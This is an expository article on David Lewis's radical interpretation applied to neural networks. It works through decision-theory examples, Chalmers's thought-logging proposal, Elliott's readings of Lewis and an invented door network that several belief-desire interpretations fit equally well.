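# Lewis's Radical Interpretation Applied to a Neural Network Whose Physical Facts Are All Known

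## Lewis's question about Karl, and the physical facts about a network

In the philosophy of mind and language, radical interpretation is the problem of how facts about what someone believes, wants and means depend on facts that involve no believing, wanting or meaning. Donald Davidson named the problem in 1973, building on W. V. Quine's thought experiment about a linguist who has to translate a wholly unknown language. David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) restated it more broadly. Philosophers have mostly discussed the problem for human beings, but it also arises for artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current chatbots. There it becomes practical, because engineers can examine a network far more completely than physiologists can examine a person.

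### Karl

Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows everything about a man named Karl as a physical system and nothing about him as a person. Lewis calls these physical facts P. They include how Karl moves, what light and sound he takes in, the masses and charges of his particles, and his whole physical past. P also includes causal and counterfactual dependences, so it covers what Karl would do in circumstances that never arise. It leaves out anything described in mental terms. For example, P includes the path Karl's fingers trace when he signs a check, but not the fact that he is signing one.

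From P, the interpreter has to work out Ao, Ak and M. Ao is Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them in our language, Ak is the same beliefs and desires as Karl would express them in his, and M is the meanings of the sentences of Karl's language, which for Lewis are chiefly their truth conditions. In Lewis's Pig Latin example, an interpreter could know whether Karl believes that snow is white without knowing whether "ownsnay isyay itewhay" is a sentence with which he could express one of his beliefs, and vice versa. Because beliefs and desires come in degrees and change over time, a full entry in Ao has the form "Karl believes (or desires), to degree d, at time t, the proposition that such-and-such a sentence of ours expresses in a given context."

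Lewis asks what makes it true that Karl thinks and wants what he does, or in his words, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He explicitly denies that he is asking how anyone could find out what Karl thinks. An X-ray can show that a leg is broken, but the leg is broken because of the state of the bone. Lewis wants to know what plays the bone's role for Karl's thoughts and desires. The all-knowing interpreter only dramatizes this question, and Lewis is willing to drop him. A real investigator has less data, less time and a worse memory, but none of that affects what makes it true that Karl wants a sandwich.

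The question presupposes, as Lewis says, that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings. He calls this a minimal materialism. It does not guarantee that P determines a single interpretation. If P left two interpretations of Karl equally good, both would be equally good for his physical duplicate too, and the two men would still not differ. The presupposition rules out only a further fact, beyond P, that makes one of them an optimist and the other a pessimist.

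Davidson gives his interpreter less to start from than Lewis does. The interpreter watches speakers in their surroundings and notices, say, that they hold "Gavagai!" true when a rabbit runs past. But someone holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson therefore has the interpreter assume that the speaker believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in his place. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson also lets the interpreter know which sentences the speaker holds true. Holding true is already an attitude, even if the interpreter does not yet know its content, so David Chalmers (2025) simplifies a little in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* when he describes this interpreter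 as restricted to behavior.

Lewis treats Davidson's task as one part of his own: given Karl's beliefs in Karl's words (Ak), solve for the same beliefs in our words (Ao) and for the meanings of Karl's words (M). He thinks this approach relies too much on language and neglects what people's other behavior shows about their beliefs. The difference in starting point matters a lot for neural networks, because many of them produce no sentences for Davidson's interpreter to work with. For those networks, Ak and M are empty, and only Ao remains to be solved for.

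### Beliefs and desires as numbers

Degrees of belief and desire call for some notation, and decision theory supplies it. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, down to the last detail. A proposition, such as that it rains today, corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. A *credence function*, C, spreads a total of 1 over the worlds, and someone's credence in rain is the sum of what C gives to the rainy worlds. A *utility function*, U, gives each world a number for how much the person wants that world to be the actual one. An interpretation, in the sense that Lewis's question needs, is a pair of C and U. (Real worlds are far too many and too detailed to list, so examples lump them together.)

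Take Anna, who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She would rather not carry one and hates getting wet.

| How the day goes | Anna's credence | Utility with umbrella | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark sky at breakfast, then rain | 0.24 | 5 | 0 |
| Dark sky, no rain | 0.16 | 7 | 10 |
| Clear sky, then rain | 0.06 | 5 | 0 |
| Clear sky, no rain | 0.54 | 7 | 10 |

Before she looks out of the window, her credence in rain is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by her credence in that outcome. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 7 = 6.4. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × 10 = 7.0, so she should leave it.

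Then she opens the curtains and sees a dark sky. *Conditionalization* is the standard rule for updating on new evidence. She drops the worlds that the evidence rules out and scales up the remaining credences in proportion until they sum to 1. The two dark-sky rows had a total credence of 0.40, so her new credence in rain is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8, against 4.0 for leaving it, so she should take it. Her desires have stayed the same. Lewis says that the zero and the unit of desire are arbitrary, because doubling every utility and adding 3 would change none of her choices.

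Decision theory normally derives the act from C and U, whereas radical interpretation infers C and U from the act and everything else in P.

This table describes Anna's total state without being written in her head. Edward Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, which defends Lewis's theory against what Elliott takes to be common misreadings, draws on a comparison from one of Lewis's letters. We describe temperatures with numbers because the relations between the numbers match the relations between the temperatures, but a warm room does not have the number 22 written in it. In the same way, C and U describe a person's total state by its typical causes and effects. So if an engineer searched a network for a stored list of credences and found none, that would not show that the network has no credences.

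### What a network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple further step, such as replacing any negative result with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. A unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 has the activation 6 − 4 = 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so the activation is 0. A *forward pass* runs an input through all the layers to produce an output. The weights stay the same from one forward pass to the next, while the activations depend on the input.

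The weights come from training, mostly by *gradient descent*. Suppose a network has a single weight, 0.5, which multiplies its input. The training example has input 3 and correct answer 3. The output is 1.5 and the squared error is 2.25. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1.5 − 3) × 3 = −9, so increasing the weight will reduce the error. The training program multiplies the slope by a small number, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight, which rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The network now outputs 2.85 for the same input, and the squared error falls to 0.0225. Training a large model repeats this step very many times, adjusting billions of weights at once.

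Chalmers suggests that a network's weights and activations roughly correspond to dispositional and occurrent attitudes. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep. That belief is dispositional, and in a network he would look for it in the weights. A judgment that someone is making at this moment is occurrent, and its counterpart would be in the activations.

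### What P contains for a network

If a neural network takes Karl's place, P includes its full input–output function, meaning the response it would give to every possible input, whether or not anyone supplies it. P also includes the result of any intervention, such as what the network would output if someone set a particular activation to zero halfway through the forward pass and let the rest run. It includes the training history, from the initial weights through each example and update, and the surroundings, meaning what supplies the network's inputs and what its outputs cause. Lewis's own list includes the forces, light, sounds and chemicals that pass between Karl and his surroundings. Elliott's restatement is more explicit and adds environment, evolutionary ancestry, potential futures and counterfactual histories.

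We can obtain almost none of the physical facts about Karl. No one can record every neuron in a living person, or return him to the state he was in at noon and ask a different question. With a network, both are routine. An engineer who has the weights can read each one exactly, store every activation, and rerun the same forward pass with one number changed. If the network is small, the engineer can also find out how it would have turned out with different training, by retraining it from the same starting weights with one example left out.

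The engineer still falls short of Lewis's interpreter, partly because a network has too many possible inputs to test. A language model that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000 to the power of 100 possible inputs that are 100 pieces long, a number with 470 digits. The engineer can find the response to any one of them but will only ever see a tiny fraction of the responses. Chalmers also points to a limit of principle. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt, so if some of a system's attitudes depended on whether it halts, an interpreter who was himself a computing system could not always know them. A single forward pass through a fixed number of layers always ends, so this worry applies to systems that feed their outputs back in as inputs and may go on indefinitely. Both limits restrict what an interpreter can find out, but they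 don't affect Lewis's question about what the physical facts determine.

A different gap is easier to overlook. People often speak as if having the weights file were having everything, and a good deal of P is not in that file:

- The file is a list of numbers, and some further specification has to say which unit each number belongs to and what the units do with their sums.
- Activations exist only while the network runs.
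- The training history has left its effects in the weights, but no record of itself. A file that contains 0.95 does not reveal that the weight was once 0.5, or that the example had the answer 3; countless other starting points and examples lead to the same number.
- Nothing in the file fixes what the inputs come from. The same weights could open the vents of a real greenhouse or run in a simulation of one.

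The last two items matter to Lewis's presupposition because two copies of one file with different pasts or surroundings differ in P. The presupposition therefore allows them to have different beliefs but does not require it. Chalmers reports that, on the most popular view, the contents of thoughts depend partly on the thinker's environment. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that the beliefs he is concerned with are "in the head", fixed by brain states and their causal roles, although he also came to think that those roles depend partly on others of Karl's kind.

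### Computational interpretation and the thought log

Chalmers proposes a modified version of Lewis's question for AI systems, which he calls *computational interpretation*. The given facts are now computational: the algorithm the system is running, the states it is in, and any relevant facts about the environment. For a neural network, he lists structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history. The task is to work out the system's attitudes from these facts.

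The computational facts leave out the hardware details that P includes, such as the voltages in the chips. According to an earlier paper, *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. If that is right, moving from P to the computational facts discards the material but keeps the pattern of causes. That should be a small loss for Lewis, who holds that a state counts as a belief because of the causal role it typically plays. Someone who thinks belief requires living tissue will not consider the loss small.

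Such a person may also object that networks have no beliefs, which would make the question empty. Chalmers answers that one can study "generalized" attitudes without deciding whether their bearers have minds. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. Lewis could reply differently. For him, our common-sense theory of persons defines belief and desire, so whatever fits that theory closely enough has them. The theory also includes the empirical claim that nearly every human being fits it, which is why he is confident that Karl's case has a solution. That claim covers only humans, so one would have to check whether a given network fits.

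The practical side of Chalmers's proposal is *thought logging*, which would use the algorithmic facts about an AI system to produce a running list of its attitudes. In his toy chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, then the move. Chalmers notes that Lewis had already offered a format for the entries, consisting of a degree, a time and a sentence. A complete log is impossible because anything that believes p arguably also believes p-or-q for every q, so Chalmers suggests logging only the active or the most significant attitudes. Later versions might add the system's reasons for each attitude, or the internal mechanism responsible for it. He acknowledges that no broad and reliable technique for any of this exists yet.

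Chalmers presents thought logging as a real-life version of Lewis's problem. Lewis said that interpreting Karl was no real-life task, and Chalmers puts this down largely to missing data, because nobody has full knowledge of Karl's brain states and behavior, whereas we can come close for an AI system. The point about data is fair, but it was not Lewis's reason, and he mentions the real investigator's missing data only to set it aside as irrelevant to his topic. Full access to a network makes discovery much easier, but an engineer who has recorded every activation still needs principles that connect those numbers to beliefs in order to work out which interpretation they make correct. Chalmers accepts this elsewhere in the same paper, where the route to a thought log combines complete knowledge of the system with a complete theory of what gives mental states their contents, and he says that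 nobody has such a theory.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract from June 2026, raises a sharper worry about the log. If incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, there may be no unique sequence of thoughts to recover, and what the logger prints will depend on choices its designers made beforehand. The argument draws on Quine and Davidson, but it also applies to Lewis's version, since his presupposition allows several interpretations to fit equally well. How serious the worry is depends on how many interpretations the constraints rule out.

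## The constraints Lewis used to answer it

In 1974 Lewis proposed six principles that a correct interpretation of Karl must satisfy, at least approximately. Each constrains one or more of the four bodies of fact in the problem: the physical facts (P), Karl's attitudes in our words (Ao), the same attitudes in his words (Ak), and his meanings (M).

| Principle | Facts it connects | What it requires |
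|---|---|---|
| Charity | P and Ao | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life history |
| Rationalization | P and Ao | His beliefs and desires give good reasons for his behavior |
| Truthfulness | Ao and M | Some of his attitudes make him party to a convention of truthfulness in his language |
| Generativity | M alone | Finite and preferably simple rules yield the truth conditions of his sentences |
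| Manifestation | P and Ak, and slightly Ao | His dispositions to speak normally reveal his beliefs |
| Triangle | Ao, Ak and M | His attitudes are the same in his words as in ours |

Lewis allows that some of the six constraints may be redundant and that he may have missed others. Four of the six concern language, so only Charity and Rationalization apply to a network that produces no sentences.

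Rationalization applies at each moment. The interpreter describes the ways Karl could behave at that moment in purely physical terms, so that exactly one of them happens. The one that happens should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it, by the beliefs and desires the interpreter assigns. Suppose Anna has seen the dark sky and takes her umbrella. If the interpreter gives her the utilities in the earlier table and a credence of 0.3 in rain, the assignment violates the constraint, because leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility (7.0 against 6.4). A credence of 0.6 satisfies it. But 0.3 also satisfies it if the interpreter supposes that she likes carrying an umbrella on dry days and raises that utility from 7 to 9. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.8, against 7.0 for leaving it.

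Charity counts against the second interpretation, since most of us would expect rain after seeing that sky. A crude version of the principle gives Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other principles allow. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's circumstances, so if his evidence was misleading, we give him the errors we would have made in his place. Roughly the same inductive method should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his, and roughly the same basic values should lead from our beliefs to our desires and from his beliefs to his desires. The match need only be rough, because training can change the method and the values themselves, for example by teaching someone to like raw eel. When someone objects that this measures Karl by our opinions, Lewis asks whether we should use opinions we don't hold instead.

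### Attitudes before language

Lewis considers several orders in which the all-knowing interpreter could apply the principles. One follows Davidson. The interpreter makes a tentative guess at Karl's beliefs by Charity, uses his dispositions to speak to find his beliefs as expressed in his own language, and then works out his meanings while revising the guess. The interpreter uses behavior other than speech only at the end, to fill in Karl's desires. Lewis objects that this order relies too much on language and wastes the Truthfulness principle.

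Lewis prefers to start with the attitudes. The interpreter fills in Ao from P, using Rationalization and Charity, and treats Karl's speech as one more kind of movement that Karl has reasons for. The interpreter then works out the meanings. Karl's desire not to utter "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present, and his coming to believe that one is present when he hears the word, are among the attitudes that help to fix what it means. The interpreter gets Ak last, by translating, and Manifestation then holds automatically. If no part of the problem could be solved separately, the interpreter could test every complete solution against all six principles at once, which Lewis says would be no great defeat.

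An interpreter who starts with a language model's attitudes at first treats its text only as behavior to explain. The interpreter gives a sentence such as "I believe it will rain" no special authority until they have worked out, on other grounds, what the model believes and wants.

In *Lewis on Intentionality* (2004), Stalnaker doubts that Lewis can explain attitudes before language. He reads Lewis as a global descriptivist, for whom the correct interpretation of someone's total theory is the admissible one that comes closest to making it true. This explains how to interpret sentences, and Stalnaker does not see how to extend it to thought without assuming that people think in sentences. Lewis framed the problem in terms of language because he was replying to Hilary Putnam, who had posed it that way, but he said he would rather begin with attitudes. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983)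 contains a short account that does begin with them.

### Fit and humanity

Lewis starts from a subject who is in some inner state and could be in others. The subject's surroundings cause these states through the senses, and the states cause one another and behavior. The task is to assign contents to the states, given their causal roles. The first constraints are principles of *fit*. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. A system of beliefs and desires according to which raising the hand is a good means to one's ends should typically cause that intention. If round things in front of the eyes typically cause some state, that state is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round, and it should typically cause a belief that something round is there.

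Lewis puts this into a formula. Let C be the subject's credences before any evidence, U the subject's utilities, and E a possible course of evidence. C and U fit the subject if and only if, for every E, the state that E would put the subject in causes behavior whose expected utility, calculated from U and C conditionalized on E, is at least as high as that of any alternative.

For Anna, this gives two conditions. After a dark sky her credence in rain is 0.6, so she should take the umbrella. After a clear sky it is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8, and leaving it 9.0. Her C and U fit only if she would take the umbrella under a dark sky and leave it under a clear one. Both conditions apply even if she never sees a clear sky.

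Elliott points out that fit also links the states to one another. With Anna's utilities, any credence in rain of 0.375 or more makes taking the umbrella best, so her behavior under the dark sky fits 0.5 or 0.9 as well as 0.6. But Lewis stipulates that when evidence moves a subject from one state to the next, the later state gets the earlier credences conditionalized on that evidence. An interpreter who accepts the credences in the breakfast table must therefore assign 0.6 once Anna sees the dark sky.

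Lewis calls the formula's simplifications "dire". Among other things, it leaves out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of people's logical competence. He did not think repairing these would remove its main weakness, which is that a perverse interpretation can fit as well as a reasonable one. He therefore supplements fit with principles of *humanity*, which are presumptions about what a subject is apt to believe and want, and which evidence can override. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) gives the example that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Common sense also limits which hypotheses someone finds plausible before seeing evidence, and it counts against gerrymandered contents, such as a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday.

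Humanity and Charity overlap, but Elliott warns against equating them. In 1974, Charity applied to one person and his evidence. It included both the presumptions about priors and desires that now belong to humanity and the rule for learning from evidence that now belongs to fit. Fit and humanity govern the contents of states with typical causal roles, and humanity mainly breaks ties between interpretations that fit equally well.

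### Contents as indices

Elliott also explains humanity through a comparison with temperature, taken from Lewis's letters. Celsius and Fahrenheit reflect the relations between temperatures equally well, and only a choice of zero and unit settles which number a room gets. According to Elliott, humanity supplies similar fixed points for contents. The comparison is weaker here, because two interpretations that fit equally well can disagree about whether Anna expects a disaster tomorrow, while 20 °C and 68 °F do not disagree about the room.

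On this view contents are *indices*, labels that keep track of where a state sits in a network of causes and effects. Many cognitive scientists instead start with inner representations and use their contents to help explain what the representations cause. Lewis thought it plausible that the brain contains such representations, but he held that common sense doesn't settle whether it does, so the definition of belief should leave the question open.

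The indices that track causal roles can differ from the words we use to report beliefs. In Elliott's example, Karl watches someone sneak through the shadows but cannot see that it is Bernard. The index that best captures the causal role of Karl's state represents the person in front of him as sneaking, but it need not assign high credence to Bernard's sneaking. We may still say that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking, because he is looking at Bernard. Lewis thought ordinary belief reports mix several ways of assigning content, so a correct C and U for a network would not alone settle which belief reports about it are true.

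In 1994 Lewis also says that the unit with content is the whole system of beliefs and desires. The system may divide into smaller parts, but he thinks common sense gives no useful guidance on how. Anna takes her umbrella when she expects rain only because she hates getting wet. Someone who expected rain but loved it might leave the umbrella at home. The unit is the whole system because only the whole system has typical behavior of its own.

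### Beliefs as whatever fills the role

Fit and humanity describe what beliefs and desires typically do and what contents they tend to have. To say what beliefs and desires are, Lewis adds *analytic functionalism*, the view that our everyday concepts define mental states by their causal roles. He had already proposed in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) that a mental state is whatever state has the right causal connections to stimuli, behavior and other mental states. He treats heat the same way in *New Work*. Heat is whatever occupies the heat-role, and physicists discovered that molecular motion occupies it.

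The definition looks circular, since the role of belief mentions desire and the role of desire mentions belief. Lewis avoids circularity by defining all the states at once with a single complex role. Each name refers to the state that occupies its place in that role. The role also includes sensory causes and behavior, which connect the states to the physical world.

Which physical state occupies a role is then a question for science. The possible occupants Lewis lists in *Reduction of Mind* include activity in neurons, in a silicon chip, and in an enormous assemblage of beer cans. He thinks we already know enough to rule out the chip and the cans in our own case, but the definition allows them. It therefore also allows a neural network to have beliefs. Whether any of the network's states comes close enough to the role depends partly on which population sets the standard for what is typical.

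### How the 1974 paper misleads

Elliott argues that the 1974 paper is the source of many misreadings of Lewis. In 1994 Lewis himself advised caution about it, because it began as a conversation with Davidson and he had granted too much as common ground. In a letter that Elliott quotes, he called the paper "too behaviouristic".

In his 1994 text, Lewis starts from an inner state and gives it the contents that make the best sense of the behavior it typically causes. A behaviorist, he says there, ascribes to the subject whatever attitudes make the best sense of the subject's dispositions, and needs no inner cause. The two approaches can give different results for an unusual person. Karl may be in the state that is, in most people, a desire for fame, even though the best interpretation of his own behavior would not include one. The 1994 text therefore contradicts the reading on which Lewis holds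 that Karl's beliefs and desires consist in how he behaves in response to evidence. Elliott lists Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, and Anandi Hattiangadi among those who read Lewis this way.

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, also separates Lewis from Davidson, but for a different reason. He defines interpretivism as the thesis that, a priori, the judgments of an ideal interpreter capture exactly what a subject believes and wants. Lewis can drop his interpreter, so Byrne does not count him as an interpretivist. Lewis's requirement of inner causes rules out behaviorism, but the fact that he can drop the interpreter does not, because behaviorists can drop it too. For example, Byrne describes a theory that equates believing that snow is white with a disposition to produce certain strings of symbols, and he does not count it as interpretivist.

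Another misreading treats evidence and behavior as separate constraints. Hattiangadi (2019) models the theory as a vote in which Ms Charity ranks interpretations by how well they suit Karl's evidence, Ms Rationalization ranks them by how well they suit his behavior, and Ms Naturalness prefers simple contents. Suppose Anna's neighbor Ben also saw the dark sky this morning and took an umbrella, but would have taken one under a clear sky too. Ms Charity and Ms Rationalization must each rank interpretations the same way for Anna and Ben, because the two saw the same sky and did the same thing. Fit distinguishes the neighbors, because Anna's C and U make leaving the umbrella the better choice under a clear sky.

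Elliott concedes that Lewis's 1974 wording suggests the voting model. He objects that the vote ignores how Karl would act on evidence he never gets, which any sensible functionalist must consider. If Karl fears clowns, he is disposed to run from red noses even if he never sees one. Elliott would accept a vote between fit and humanity in which fit comes first. For a network, the vote Hattiangadi describes would count only the inputs the network happened to receive and the outputs it gave, and would ignore the rest of its input–output function.

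Elliott counts Lara Buchak and J. Robert G. Williams among those who think Lewis chooses the attitudes that make a subject as rational as possible. Lewis does sometimes speak of the attitudes that best rationalize behavior, but Elliott takes this to mean the attitudes that best match common sense, and it is part of common sense that people make mistakes. Lewis supports this reading in 1994, when he writes that folk psychology can be a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality". His 1983 formula is stricter, since it requires perfect conditionalization and the best act after any evidence whatever. Applying it to a network without loosening it sets a higher standard than Lewis thought belief requires.

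Others, including Adam Pautz, object that Lewis needs to know Karl's experiences and options before he can interpret him. Williams (2019) gives the example of an option-fatalist, who is always certain that what she does is the only thing she can do. Every act is then the best one she thinks available, so Rationalization can never rule out interpreting someone this way. Elliott answers that Lewis's theory settles options, experiences and beliefs together, and that someone with reasonable initial credences and a normal life would not come to hold the fatalist's beliefs. This answer depends on humanity and on what counts as a normal life, both of which are harder to specify for a network than for a person.

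Hattiangadi and H. Orri Stefánsson (2021) take Lewis to rely on representation theorems, which recover credences and utilities from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. On their reading, the interpreter gets the preferences from choices. Elliott illustrates the difficulty of doing this with Karl, who is on a bicycle and facing another cyclist in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes, then to continue, and would least like to stop. To find out whether he prefers continuing to stopping, we might ask what he would do if he could not change lanes. But if he learned that he could not, he might conclude that the other cyclist could not either, and stop. His choice would then reflect the new belief rather than his original preference. Elliott says that Lewis uses what people would do after learning things, and that this does not require beliefs and desires to be recoverable from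 preferences alone.

### Common sense as the authority

Lewis justifies the principles by appeal to the common-sense theory of persons, which he thinks defines *belief*, *desire* and *meaning*. He argues that because everyone shares these concepts, the theory that defines them must be shared too. He therefore excludes "esoteric scientific findings" that go beyond common sense, "on pain of changing the subject".

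Lewis held that decision theory, without its frills, is not an esoteric finding but a systematization of platitudes that everyone accepts, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. He didn't think people had to be able to state the principles. In 1994 he compared common-sense psychology to our tacit grasp of grammar, and in a letter that Elliott quotes he required only that someone could recognize a principle, once it was explained, as "something he believed all along".

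Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, can therefore help show which state occupies the role of belief by discovering how a network stores information, but it cannot add a condition to that role. For example, an engineer who counts only linearly decodable information as belief is introducing a new concept.

People developed common-sense psychology by watching one another, so it is unclear whether it applies to machines. Lewis says in *Reduction of Mind* that we should not dismiss the idea that it applies to space aliens. An alien's movements may not involve knees or feet like ours, so we need another way to describe its behavior. Lewis describes a kick by what it would do in ordinary circumstances, with a ball in front of the kicker and a teammate some distance away. This description does not presuppose a mind. One could similarly describe a network's output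 as a number that would open a greenhouse vent if the usual equipment were attached.

### Three kinds of indeterminacy

Lewis distinguishes three ways in which several interpretations could be equally correct. He readily accepts one of them, that the truth conditions of Karl's sentences do not settle how to parse them or what their parts mean, as Quine's examples suggest. This indeterminacy does not affect beliefs and desires, so it does not arise for a network without language.

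Lewis also accepts indeterminacy of compromise. If no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, there may be several equally good ways to balance them. He mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example, and a network that behaves inconsistently could be a similar case.

The third possibility is that two different interpretations satisfy every constraint perfectly. Lewis says we should "hold the line" here. If you proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, differing in more than grammar, he says "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo and says that no proof could convince him otherwise. Elliott describes it as a conjecture that Lewis does not prove. It sounds like a policy, because it treats every counterexample as a reason to look for more constraints.

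Lewis does come close to stating an argument for the policy when he discusses language in *New Work*. He says that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation, and he calls this a "Moorean fact", after G. E. Moore, meaning something we know better than we know the premises of any argument against it. So if the constraints we have listed allow very different interpretations, the list must be incomplete. The corresponding argument for Karl would be that his beliefs and desires are fairly determinate, that the constraints determine them, and that if the known constraints allow two perfect solutions, some constraint is missing. The argument is valid, and for a human being its first premise is plausible. Anna, for example, does expect rain, and it would take a remarkable proof to persuade her that there is no fact about whether she does.

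Lewis followed this policy when fit turned out to allow perverse interpretations. Instead of concluding that thought is indeterminate, he argued that some contents are more eligible than others, which his six principles of 1974 do not say explicitly. His own rules keep him from adding whatever constraint would solve a problem. A new constraint has to be something that people would recognize as part of what they already believed about one another, and it has to govern interpretation itself. Putnam objected that any constraint a theorist proposes is only more theory, which itself needs interpreting. As Stalnaker explains, Lewis replies that the correct interpretation must *conform* to the constraint; the subject need not believe it. So if engineers gave a thought-logging program a rule for breaking ties, the rule would determine what the program prints, but it would not make the network believe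 one thing rather than the other.

The credo is much weaker for a network, because we have no independent reason to be sure that a network's beliefs and desires are determinate. Suppose someone proved that two perfect interpretations exist for a network. If the same proof worked for Karl, the credo would give us reason to look for a missing constraint. That constraint would come from our general theory of belief and desire, so it might settle the network's case too. But if the proof depended on something peculiar to the network, such as how little evidence it can receive or how few things it can do, Karl's determinacy would give us no reason to look for a missing constraint.

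## How many belief–desire pairs fit a network's behavior

Rival interpretations may fit a network either for a reason that applies equally to Karl, the person in Lewis's paper, or because the network does so little. An interpreter can see both in a very small network, by listing what it would do after every possible input and testing each interpretation against the whole list.

### The door network

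The door network, an invented example, controls a device that stands before a left door and a right door, with a coin behind one of them. Two lamps, a and b, each point right or left. The network receives +1 for a lamp that points right and −1 for a lamp that points left. Its single hidden unit has activation h = 2a + b. The network scores Right as h − 2, Left as −h − 2, and Stay as 0, and the device does whichever act has the highest score.

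| Lamp a | Lamp b | h | Score for Right | Score for Left | Score for Stay | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 1 | −5 | 0 | Right |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | Stay |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | Stay |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 1 | 0 | Left |

The device opens a door only when both lamps point to it. The network receives no information about the coin, even after a door opens, and it carries nothing over from one forward pass to the next. The four rows are its whole input–output function, so an interpreter who uses only behavior has no more facts to collect.

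### Three readings

On the *coin-seeking* reading, the network wants the coin. Its utility function U gives 1 to opening the door with the coin, 0 to opening the empty door and 0.75 to staying. Its credence function C treats the two doors as equally likely to hide the coin, and treats lamp a as pointing to the coin 4/5 of the time and lamp b 2/3 of the time, with independent errors. If both lamps point to the right door, the odds that the coin is there are 4 to 1 times 2 to 1, or 8 to 1. The credence is then 8/9, so opening the right door has an expected utility of about 0.89, which is more than the 0.75 for staying. If lamp a points right and lamp b points left, the odds are 4 to 1 times 1 to 2, or 2 to 1. The credence is then 2/3, which is less than 0.75, so staying is better.

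On the *reversed* reading, the network wants to avoid the coin. U is 1 for opening the empty door, 0 for opening the door with the coin, and 0.75 for staying. Under C, lamp a is correct only 1/5 of the time and lamp b only 1/3. When both lamps point right, the credence that the coin is on the right is 1/9, so the right-hand door is very probably the empty one the network wants.

On the *lamp-following* reading, the network wants only to go where both lamps point. U gives 1 to opening a door that both lamps point to and 0 to anything else, and C can put the coin anywhere. When the lamps disagree, every act has an expected utility of 0. Staying then ties for best, which is all that Lewis's formula requires. (A small cost for opening any other door would break the tie.)

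| Lamps (a, b) | Credence in coin on right: coin-seeking | Credence in coin on right: reversed | Expected utility of Right, Left, Stay: coin-seeking and reversed | Expected utility of Right, Left, Stay: lamp-following | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.75 | 1, 0, 0 | Right |
| +1, −1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67, 0.33, 0.75 | 0, 0, 0 | Stay |
| −1, +1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0.75 | 0, 0, 0 | Stay |
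| −1, −1 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0.11, 0.89, 0.75 | 0, 1, 0 | Left |

All three readings fit on all four inputs, and so do infinitely many others. The coin-seeking reading still fits if staying has any utility from 2/3 to 8/9. If staying has a utility of 0.75, both lamps could be correct 2/3 of the time, which gives a credence of 4/5 when they agree and 1/2 when they disagree. Lamp b could even be more reliable than lamp a. If lamp a is correct 2/3 of the time and lamp b 3/4, the credence is 6/7 when they agree. When they disagree, it is 3/5 in favor of the door that lamp b points to, so staying is still best.

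### Why the reversed reading fits

*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) argues that fit leaves interpretation radically open for any subject. Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if they are alike in the subject's evidence and behavior. Any decent world is equivalent to some "horrendously counterinductive" ones, where the patterns in the subject's evidence break down wherever the subject isn't looking, and to some where everything unobserved is horribly nasty. Fit depends only on the total credence and average utility of each class of equivalent worlds, not on how credence and utility are distributed within the class. Swapping equivalent worlds in a sensible interpretation can therefore produce a perverse one that fits just as well.

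The proof uses rearrangements that move worlds only within their own cells, where a cell is a class of equivalent worlds. For any such rearrangement, C* and U* give each world w the original credence and utility of the world that the rearrangement pairs with w.

1. Each cell has the same total credence as before, because C* adds up the same numbers in a different order.
2. Each cell also has the same total of credence times utility, because the two numbers move together.
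3. All the worlds in a cell agree on whether the subject receives evidence E and then does B. So the worlds where both happen make up whole cells. The expected utility of B after E is the total of credence times utility over those cells, divided by their total credence, and neither total has changed.

C* and U* therefore give every act the same expected utility as C and U do after every course of evidence, so if C and U fit the network's behavior, C* and U* do too.

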